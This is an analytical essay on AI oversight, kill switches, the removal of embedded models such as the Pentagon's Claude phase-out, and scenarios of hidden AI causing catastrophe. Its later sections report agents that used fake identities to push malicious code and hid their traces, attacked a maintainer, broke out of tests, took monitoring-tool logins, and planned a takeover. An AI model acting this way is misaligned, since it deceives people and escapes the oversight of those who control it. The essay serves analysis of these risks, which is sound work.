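For high-risk systems, the Act requires detailed documentation and automatic logs. Article 74 lets national authorities examine the documents and the developers' training and testing data. They can also demand the source code if they need it to check compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. Article 25 deals with part of the contract problem by requiring component suppliers to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs.

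These rules were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. Even then, most developers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor. The inspection powers belong to public authorities, so a journalist or a rejected job applicant cannot use them. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

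Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor mainly compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. For example, if it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The auditor does not have to explain the difference, and the law sets no minimum ratio.

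The law covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. If an employer hasn't published an audit, an outsider cannot tell whether it is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law requiring employers to commission an audit of their hiring tools. The responsible department relied on complaints and had received only two in two years. That low number is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants cannot complain about a tool they have never heard of. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three quarters of them never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's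 auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

The US government relies mainly on voluntary agreements for access to the most advanced models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework works as a licensing system in practice. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for more than two weeks.

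According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a separate accord on 29 September. The companies agreed that developers of advanced models should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirement.

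The public knows even less about the government's own tests. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that officials would not release details of the June framework. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether government testers see a model's weights and training records or only its answers.

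## Why an embedded system is hard to stop or remove

Suppose an inspector finds a serious fault in the water company's forecasting model. The company could halt the model, which can take seconds, or replace it with another. It could also remove the model entirely, but that can take many months because it means also removing everything staff have built around the model, including the ordering agent, the billing program that uses the forecasts, and the instructions people have written for both.

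| Act | What the company needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the model | A switch that works even if the programs around the model misbehave, and someone with the authority to use it | Systems that depend on the forecasts stop, or carry on with old ones |
| Replace the model | Another model that the company has approved and tested with the connected systems | The new model makes mistakes that staff don't know to look for |
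| Remove everything built around it | A list of every program and routine that relies on the model | A program missing from the list breaks weeks later |

Stopping an embedded system can cause harm if other systems still depend on its output. A pump controller that receives no new demand forecast might stop, repeat yesterday's settings, or treat the missing value as zero demand. If it assumes zero demand, it adds no chlorine, and the town gets undisinfected water. Whoever connected the two systems determined which of these happens, perhaps without thinking about it.

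### How a fast halt works

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Control Room gives each research job an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the software that runs the model, which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop order, Control Room refuses permission and the model produces nothing more for that job. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly to cope with the volume of requests.

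OpenAI put the check at this point because its research programs change often but all reach a model through the same few routes. The halt therefore doesn't rely on a faulty program to stop itself.

If Control Room, OpenAI's system for stopping AI models, breaks down, jobs cannot get any output. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule applied first to research on the most advanced models and was due to extend to other research within days. The rule suits research, where a stopped job usually loses only time. A waterworks would need a different rule, because its pumps have to keep running when the model stops.

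The 35-second halt covers research jobs, not the models that OpenAI's customers use. Those run on separate infrastructure, and Raj reports that OpenAI already has ways to take a model down there. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the program around a research model may keep running after the halt, although it gets no more output from the model. If the model had already written and started a harmful script, somebody might have to stop it separately. OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many halts were false alarms.

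The 35 seconds start only when the order arrives. At their busiest during the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents could have taken about three more actions in that time. But the company took more than eight days to begin stopping them. Goryachev (2026) reports that OpenAI described a 30-minute window for checking alerts in September, with fully automatic shutdown as the eventual goal. According to The Insider, a monitoring model can now order a halt itself. This removes the wait for a person, but any false alarm then interrupts legitimate research.

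The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would require developers of powerful AI to be able to shut it down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. The bill was still with a House committee in early September.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model to run on the US military's classified networks. In early 2026 the company insisted on contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused the terms. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the US military used Claude in the war.

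A Pentagon memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's AI technology, a period that ended on 2 September. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors also had to stop using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work. Only the department's chief information officer could grant exemptions, and only for critical operations with no workable alternative. Units requesting one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

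Claude's role was probably less dramatic than the list of systems suggests. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, described Claude as more like a chatbot that sat on top of existing software. It could not launch a weapon, and a source told CBS News that its main military task was sifting through intelligence reports.

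Switching Claude off would therefore have slowed the people who relied on it without disabling any missiles. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day, with AI doing analysis that used to take days.

Early in the phase-out, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, predicted minimal disruption. According to MeriTalk, he told a conference that the department had already deployed OpenAI's models, that others would follow, and that "the workflows are very similar".

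Scientific American argued that engineers could swap one model for another in minutes, but that the replacement needed security approval and staff had to undo each connection to Claude separately. Users also had to learn the new model's weaknesses, which would take much longer. Someone who has spent months learning where Claude goes wrong will keep checking for those mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Kahn, who studies automation bias, feared that this bias would become slightly more likely in the early stages.

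On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that even starting to move operations in Iran off Anthropic's products would take over a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The longest estimate came from Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security. He said in a Reuters story published by Military Times that recertification, in which officials approve a changed system for use on military or classified networks, could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

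Palantir's Maven is the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Reuters also reported that Maven used prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. Other developers stood to lose agents they had created to search large amounts of data. Some staff went back to searching by hand, with tools such as Excel.

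Some people delayed replacing Claude on purpose. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" it because they were still using Claude to create workflows. One federal agency's chief information officer also planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle. Small companies reacted faster. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reported within days of the ban that ten start-ups backed by one investment firm had pulled back from using Claude for defence work and were looking for a replacement.

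On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The Pentagon told the BBC on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, and multiple sources said that Claude was embedded in Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). These accounts conflict with Michael's statement about Maven, unless he meant that its main functions had moved while some analysts kept using Claude.

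Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. It won in California against wider federal restrictions but lost in Washington over the Pentagon's ban, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports.

The outcome supports Scientific American's argument more than Michael's forecast. He was right that other models would be available early, and in September he said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. But the removal took about seven months and ended about a month late. Kahn told the BBC the delay indicated that such systems are "not just plug and play".

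The delay probably had causes besides technical difficulty. The military was fighting a war, and some officials hoped the ban would end before they had to comply. The Pentagon has not explained the delay or published any measure of the disruption. It also kept using Claude during the transition, which postponed any test of how well the department could work without the model. The change as a whole took less time than the 12 to 18 months Saunders estimated, perhaps because the department had begun to bring in rival models before the ban.

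The Pentagon's announcement covers the use of Anthropic's products but does not address whether workflows and code that Claude helped write are still running. Finding them all would require better records than most organisations keep.

### Two models withdrawn in one evening

The Pentagon could keep using Claude while it looked for substitutes, but users of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could not. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, three days after the models' release, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

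Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the order. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reported that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, so the company seems to have either missed the deadline or cut users off in stages.

The effect depended on how people used the model. Anyone starting a new session got their default model or the older Opus 4.8, while anyone in the middle of a Fable 5 session got an error, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. Programs that called Fable 5 directly also got an error, with a message recommending Opus 4.8. A person can read that message and change models, but a program will change only if someone has written it to do so in advance.

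There is little evidence of serious damage. NDTV described a shock to businesses around the world but mostly quoted general warnings about depending on one supplier. A British minister said the suspension had affected customers in the United States and Britain, but am.ee's account gives no details. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* suggests a reason: Indian developers and companies had only recently begun experimenting with the models. Organisations can't build much around a model in three days, but a similar order after a year of use could do far more harm.

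GovConWire reported that some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure were the first to get Mythos 5 back, after the government approved this on 26 June. Access to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 resumed on 1 July. Fable 5 returned with a new safety filter that blocked more harmless requests during routine programming and sent them to Opus 4.8, so a customer who had tested Fable 5 before the withdrawal needed to test it again, even though its name had not changed.

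Suppliers also routinely retire models. On 15 June two older Claude models stopped accepting requests, and programs that still called them got errors instead of being switched to another model. Claude Marketplaces (2026), a digest for developers, advised searching all code for the date in the models' names. Such a search finds the calls in a company's own programs, but not those inside products it buys.

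### Preparing to do without a system

Anthropic could turn its models off in an evening, and the Pentagon could probably have blocked Claude just as quickly. Keeping the work that depends on a model going without it is harder, and requires preparation before a shutdown is needed.

One way to prepare for shutting off an embedded AI system is manual fallback, in which people can take over its work. Suppose a water company has 12 pumping stations, and a crew needs an hour to reach each one and set it by hand. The reservoirs hold six hours' supply. Three crews can take over all the stations in four hours. If the company has saved money by using AI and cutting back to one crew, the job takes 12 hours and parts of the town may run dry, so the company cannot safely shut off the AI even though the off switch still works.

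Crews also lose skills they don't practise. The Pentagon staff who returned to Excel probably still remembered working that way, but someone who joins after an AI has taken over may never learn to work without it. The company can preserve the skill by running some shifts by hand, but it then has to pay for extra staff and accept that those shifts may be slower or less accurate.

Practising a shutdown also reveals dependencies that nobody has written down. If the company turns off its forecasting model for an hour, the billing department may call to ask where the forecasts are. But if billing uses them only on the last day of each month, an hour's test on the 10th will not reveal this dependency. A longer test reveals more dependencies but causes more disruption. The company can limit the disruption by starting with one district, when demand is low and all the crews are on duty.

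Keeping a second supplier ready makes replacement faster. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. After the June withdrawal, the consultancy Gartner advised companies not to accept a supplier's automatic substitute without considering the risks. It recommended ranking the affected processes by importance, by how independently the AI acts, and by whether people can reverse the results. It said companies should then choose an approved alternative for each process, or pause work that cannot tolerate a model that behaves differently.

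Each alternative model has to pass its own tests. If a company needs 30,000 clean tests to trust one model, it needs 60,000 for two, and has to repeat half of them whenever either model changes. The second model may also share the first one's mistakes. The supplier matters too. Opus 4.8 could stand in for Fable 5 in June, but the Pentagon couldn't use it because it had banned all Anthropic products.

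Equipment such as pumps needs stricter safeguards than office software. In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, with partners in several other countries, published guidance on AI in operational technology. They advised operators to keep people involved in important decisions and to install failsafes so that an AI failure does not disrupt critical operations. The guidance doesn't bind operators by itself.

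An override is only useful if it doesn't depend on the AI it is meant to overrule. At the water company, an operator would need a separate control for the pumps and a gauge whose reading doesn't pass through the AI. The operator would also need permission to act without first proving the AI wrong, because the water may reach people's taps before anyone can finish an investigation. Separate controls and gauges cost money to install and maintain, and a mistaken override can cause a failure the AI would have avoided. The company can reduce the risk from a mistaken override by giving operators a safe fixed setting for each pump to use while they find out what has gone wrong.

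## Could hidden AI cause a catastrophe?

An override limits the damage from a faulty system only after somebody has noticed the fault. If damage builds up at a steady rate,

harm = rate of damage × (detection delay + stopping time)

The stopping time is how long it takes to end the damage after someone who can act discovers it. Two invented cases show when the detection delay matters.

| | Billing model overcharges customers | Trading program places faulty orders |
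|---|---|---|
| Rate of damage | £2,000 a day | £10 million a minute |
| Detection delay | 1,095 days (three years) | 1 minute |
| Stopping time | 5 days | 30 minutes |
| Harm | £2.2 million | £310 million |
| Harm if somebody notices at once | £10,000 | £300 million |

Noticing the problem immediately would prevent more than 99% of the harm from the billing model, but only about 3% of the harm from the trading program. The trading firm would gain far more from being able to stop the program faster. If stopping it took 5 minutes instead of 30, the firm's total loss would be £60 million.

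Some damage is done before anyone can stop it. If a fault sends too much chlorine into the water mains within ten minutes, a crew that needs thirty minutes to close the valves will be too late even if someone notices the fault immediately.

Slow damage can grow very large before anyone detects it, and harmful behaviour by AI agents has so far taken a long time to detect. In summer 2026, AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed several cases in which models attacked real computer systems during tests. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, detection took at least several days in every case, and sometimes weeks or months.

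### Damage that lasts, spreads or waits

The formula assumes that harm stops when the system stops, but some actions are irreversible. Deleting an agent does not make the medical records it published private again. Lost skills can take years to rebuild. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) gives the example of COBOL, an old programming language that many US government systems still use but few programmers learn. The shortage of COBOL programmers, which nobody had hidden, became urgent only when 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and states had to call retirees back to work to keep unemployment benefits running.

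The formula also assumes a constant rate of damage, but a program that copies itself can do damage faster as it spreads. In November 1988, a Cornell graduate student released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that reached about 6,000 machines, roughly 10% of the internet, within hours, according to Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). If the number of infected machines grew from one to 6,000 in six hours by doubling at regular intervals, it would double about every 29 minutes. Each extra half hour of delay would then double the damage, until the program ran out of machines to infect. People noticed the Morris worm because a bug made the infected computers grind to a halt, so a program that didn't disrupt the machines it infected could have spread for longer.

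Finally, an attacker may gain access long before doing any damage. Chinese hackers have kept access to American communications, energy and transport networks to prepare for later sabotage, according to Minval Politika's summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article. While the hackers wait, the rate of damage is zero, so the formula gives zero harm for the years they spend hidden. But those years make a sudden attack possible, so concealment can matter a great deal even when the damage takes only minutes.

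### Failure of power, water or finance

For a failure of essential services to become a catastrophe, three things would have to be true:

1. Operators let AI run functions that people cannot do without.
2. A failure affects many places or services at once.
3. Staff cannot restore the service by hand before the shortage starts to kill people.

In *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment on 3 December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that the first is already becoming true in the United States. They say AI is increasingly essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. A faulty control system at a utility may cut off power or water, which is more serious than the unnecessary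 fraud alert that a faulty model at a bank may cause.

RAND Europe expects some weaknesses, including dependence on one supplier and the loss of staff skills, to develop gradually and stay hard to detect until a disruption occurs. It is therefore hard to say how far they have already developed. An operator could have years of good service from a system and not realise that it can no longer do without it.

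A failure could spread because AI and infrastructure depend on each other. As Pendleton and colleagues point out, AI needs data centres, and data centres need power, water and telecommunications. For example, a power company might rely on an AI system in a distant data centre to restart the grid after a blackout. If the data centre has generator fuel for two days and the restart takes three, the company would lose the AI before the restart was finished.

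Utilities that use the same model could also fail together, just as lenders that share one can all refuse the same borrower. Suppose 50 water companies each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about 1 in 14 billion if the failures are independent, but 1 in 100 if they all come from a shared model that fails at every company at once.

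Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in or reverse the change. RAND recommends a reserve of critical workers, with paid training places, incentives for experienced staff to stay, written procedures and regular drills. It concedes that the reserve would look wasteful until there was an emergency.

The main reason for doubt is that engineers have long designed equipment to fail safely. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of predictions of AI catastrophe, develop this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Their examples include fail-safes, which put a faulty system into a safe state, and circuit breakers, which stop a system when it crosses a set limit. Regulators introduced new circuit breakers for share trading after the Flash Crash of 2010.

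These methods suit finance better than electricity or water. A stock exchange can close for five minutes without hurting anyone, but shutting down a power grid for safety causes a blackout. People notice a blackout at once, though, so a fault stays hidden mostly before the failure.

Real attacks on water systems have been serious but local. In summer 2026, Iranian hackers broke into water facilities in several US states, and officials in one county advised residents to boil their water, according to Minval Politika. They detected the problem and could warn people. A catastrophe would require many such failures at once, and there is much less evidence for simultaneous failures than for the growing use of AI.

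### Manipulation of information

In Musk's defence-stocks story, an AI starts a war by sending false information to armed forces. This would work only if the information looked genuine, the recipients acted before checking it, and nobody discovered the deception in time.

AI agents can already use fake identities to pressure people. During the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. When someone else pointed out that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity, according to Transformer.

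In February 2026, software volunteer Scott Shambaugh rejected code from another AI agent because his project accepted only human work. Within eight hours, the agent had researched his life online and published a 1,100-word attack on him that mixed facts with made-up claims, according to Mint's *Could your AI agent blackmail you* (2026).

Both agents picked their targets and tactics without detailed instructions, but each was trying to influence one person or a small group. In the Security Institute's test, a human reader caught the malicious code. These cases provide little evidence about whether an AI could mislead an army or an electorate.

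Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argue that experiments on AI persuasion are too easy a test. Some only measure whether people believe a claim. In others, researchers ask people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do anyway.

Even if their prediction is right, Musk's story could still happen. The soldiers in the story believe an enemy aircraft is overhead, so shooting it down seems in their own interest. The AI only has to deceive them about the facts. An influence campaign also doesn't need to be more persuasive than a skilled human if it is much cheaper and can contact many more people.

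A stronger objection is that armed forces check reports against radar, satellites and their own observers. If an attacker has a 10% chance of faking each of three independent sources, the chance of faking all three is 0.1%. But if officers see all three only through the same AI-written summary, an attacker who corrupts the summary can misrepresent all of them at once. Whether officers keep separate ways of checking the summary therefore matters more than how persuasive AI becomes.

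Slow manipulation of the public would be harder to detect than a false military alert. By the formula above, a long detection delay could do the most harm here. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people have blamed social media's recommendation algorithms for many social problems, but research on their effects remains inconclusive. We therefore can't say how much harm these systems have already done.

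### Agents that keep secret access

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, thinks AI agents could take over the company that develops them and then seize wider power. She describes a rogue deployment, in which agents keep running on a company's computers without its permission and resist removal. Some steps in her account have much more evidence behind them than others.

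| Step | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents break out of a test and into other systems | This has happened |
| They gain control over the tools that monitor them | Agents obtained the login details for one such tool |
| They keep running in secret despite efforts to remove them | No confirmed case |
| They recruit newer models, and the company hands more of its work to them | No confirmed case |
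| Governments and armed forces come to depend on them, and they seize power | No confirmed case |

Platformer quotes Cotra as writing in August that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with the cheating that models were known for six months earlier, not giving a 50% probability of takeover. Back then, a single agent might edit a test or open an answer file. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents cooperated for days on a plan to cheat. She thought another advance of that size could lead agents to try to establish a rogue deployment, and that they would probably be able to do so within six months.

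According to The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, agents obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters a few days after the Hugging Face attack. They also obtained login details for the security monitoring tool. This does not prove that they disabled the tool, but the second step in Cotra's account requires this kind of access.

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) reports that agents have broken out of their own test environments and into other organisations' systems. They are not known to have fully escaped their developers' control or infiltrated an organisation as insiders, though Sourbut thinks both may happen soon.

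Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) stresses that the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI. The models' weights stayed on the company's computers, so in principle OpenAI could stop every agent by shutting those computers down. This is an important limit on what happened, but it is less reassuring in Cotra's scenario, where the agents stay inside the company and rely on its staff not knowing that they need to shut anything down.

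Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, instead regard the same incident mainly as a security failure that known methods would have prevented. They point out that the agents were bad at hiding their traces and the public learned about the agents while they were still far from causing serious harm. They expect dangerous behaviour to keep appearing in milder forms first, which would give companies time to respond.

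One weakness in this reply is that people learn only about the agents they catch. In RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer compare AI agents with human spies and fraudsters, the best of whom may never be found. They expect AI insiders to be even harder to detect. The clumsiness of the July agents is therefore weak evidence that every other agent is clumsy.

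How much a search can reduce the uncertainty depends on how reliable the search is. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that agents have left a rogue deployment behind. If the search would find one 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 8%.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that public evidence is consistent with agents having set up lasting rogue deployments inside OpenAI after 12 July, according to The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety*. It is, but it is also consistent with many other possibilities. OpenAI's records would be a better guide to what happened than outsiders' inferences from the gaps in what it has published.

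Break-ins during tests seem rare, but companies run many tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real companies, according to The New Indian Express' *Questions we aren't asking of AI* (2026). At that rate, a million runs would produce about 21 break-ins. These models were taking hacking tests, and Transformer reports that an outside testing firm had given them internet access by mistake. The rate is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, where models do different tasks and often have internet access.

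An agent with a secret foothold would still need a way to exert power. Martin and Mercer note that most AI systems can affect the physical world only through other equipment, such as the control systems of a power station. Cotra's last step therefore depends on how much control people have given AI over infrastructure and armed forces by then. Limiting that control would help even if companies could not find every hidden agent.

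### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control without any AI breaking a rule. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described one way in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at improving what people can measure. A police force might use it to reduce the number of reported crimes, which is easier than making people safer. If most institutions work this way, their figures may keep improving while people understand less of what is happening and become less able to correct it.

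Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes how competition between companies could lead to catastrophe. In one of its stories, companies automate their management and increasingly trade with one another instead of serving people. A company that slows down loses business to the rest. Together, the companies end up using resources people need to survive, although no single AI planned this.

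*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument to governments and culture. Institutions serve people partly because governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army, and companies need workers and customers. If AI takes over most of these roles, citizens lose much of the bargaining power that came from being able to strike or refuse to serve.

The argument depends on four premises: AI replaces people in the roles that give them influence, institutions then take less account of them, competition makes the change hard to reverse, and people fail to agree on a remedy in time. There is some evidence that organisations are moving towards replacing people in these roles. One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* argues that AI companies want agents to work for long periods without human intervention. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack*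 describes the rapid spread of AI through US government, defence and infrastructure, including systems that act without human oversight or provide the main basis for federal decisions.

There is less evidence that institutions will stop serving people they no longer need. States that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison, since many rely little on taxing their citizens and give them little say. But Norway, which has large oil revenues, was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. This suggests that strong laws and elections can preserve people's influence if they exist before the money arrives.

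Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business. They think more and more human work will consist of telling AI what to do and supervising it. They take the social dangers seriously, including inequality, concentration of power and the decline of democracy, but consider them unlikely to threaten human existence.

Part of their own argument supports the opposing view. They accept that if a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, that person will either approve decisions without checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor. They would rely instead on audits, monitoring and limits on what an AI can do. These can work, but companies have to pay for them, and the competition Critch describes gives companies a reason to spend less on them.

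Another objection is that people could ask their own AI systems to warn them and protect their interests. If those systems follow instructions, their owners seem unlikely to gradually become powerless without noticing. But this protection would help people who own capable AI more than people who don't. Noticing the problem also wouldn't solve it if each country or company were afraid to stop first.

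Most of these changes would happen in public, so concealment matters less than it does with rogue agents, but people may miss the cumulative effect. *Engineering a Safer World*, a post on LessWrong, describes loss of control as something that happens over time, possibly as a vicious cycle. In the formula, the detection delay could last decades. The stopping time could be just as long, because institutions would have to rebuild skills and find people willing to learn them.

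### Whether hidden systems are the most serious threat

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI rarely reaches critical systems before anyone has checked it properly, although people who rank hidden AI as the gravest danger usually assume that it will. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour in order to make decisions about them, such as assessing the risk that a child will be mistreated. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old. They think one major reason is safety, because complex models are harder to test for every situation that may arise.

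They also distinguish a technology's availability from its use. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factories first had to change their layout and working methods. They argue that an AI system will similarly have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions, so one that misunderstands orders would fail before it got that far.

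Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of a hospital tool shows how this process can fail. The software company Epic sold a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so in the tests the model was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why adoption is slow, but hospitals were already using the tool when its weakness was discovered.

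There are further gaps in the argument for slow, careful adoption:

- AI can arrive in a routine software update, so an organisation may start using it without ever deciding to adopt it.
- A model that recognises tests may behave well in early, low-risk work and differently later. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and say that defenders have an advantage because they can examine a model's internals, but auditing games have found that such examinations help only sometimes.
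- They rely partly on regulation such as the EU AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.
- They exclude military AI from their analysis. The Pentagon had put Claude on classified networks by early 2026 and then took about seven months to remove it.

The figures for 2024 are also out of date, since AI's abilities and use have grown a great deal. Pendleton and colleagues now describe AI as spreading "at breakneck speed", though they don't show that most operators have let it control equipment directly. A utility might use AI widely for forecasts and maintenance but still have older programs control the valves. So whether adoption is slow depends on which uses are counted.

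Kapoor and Narayanan now say they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing models. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. They still believe that AI's wider effects on society will be gradual.

Other critics see deliberate misuse as the greatest danger. Dean Ball, a vice president at OpenAI, called the Hugging Face incident troubling but was more worried about criminals or hostile states deploying groups of agents on purpose, according to Silicon Prairies. Such attackers could give their agents better tools and clearer instructions than OpenAI's agents had. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, from the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, says that attackers already use AI to find weaknesses and target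 industrial controllers. The group's members have an interest in more spending on industrial security, but Operation Snowball, in which a criminal's agent attacked 14 organisations, supports the general point that attackers already use AI.

Deliberate misuse would often involve hidden AI, because attackers usually want to stay hidden. People worried mainly about misuse would secure networks against intruders, while those worried mainly about faulty embedded systems would examine what organisations had installed themselves. Some protections help with both problems, such as limiting what each account can do and keeping pumps under separate control.

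Incidents involving the largest known models can also be hard to classify. OpenAI knew about the models behind the attack on Hugging Face, but its leaders didn't know what the agents were doing. Both people who fear hidden AI and people who think the main danger comes from frontier models, the most advanced ones, can cite the incident as evidence.

Even when an attack is visible, people may not recognise it. *Questions we aren't asking of AI* reports that Hugging Face's alarms went off but gave the intrusion too low a priority to get attention. It concludes that thousands of actions in a few days do more to overwhelm a defender than to conceal the attacker.

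### Which disagreements are about facts

Further research could settle some of these disputes, at least in part.

| Disputed question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| How much do power and water companies depend on AI? | Reliable inventories and practice shutdowns |
| Can agents keep a rogue deployment secret? | Exercises in which one team sets up a harmless deployment and another searches for it |
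| Can AI persuade people to harm their own interests? | Records of real fraud and influence campaigns, with comparisons between human and AI efforts |
| Do institutions neglect people whose work they no longer need? | Studies of places and industries before and after automation |

Even if a security team finds every harmless deployment that its colleagues set up as a test, a more capable agent might still hide from it. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether detection is keeping up.

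Other disputes are about what "hidden AI" means. The worst incidents of 2026 involved models that their developers knew about, so they are poor evidence for the danger if the term means only systems whose existence is unknown, but some of the best evidence available if it includes known systems that act in secret.

The term "normal technology" causes similar confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal, so their term includes technologies that transform society. *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that most people would consider the broad automation Narayanan expects highly abnormal. That objection is largely about the label. *AI is Not Normal Technology* raises the more substantial objection that a technology can affect society gradually and still differ in kind from earlier ones. A tool that makes its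 own plans might need different controls from electricity, even if people adopt it slowly.

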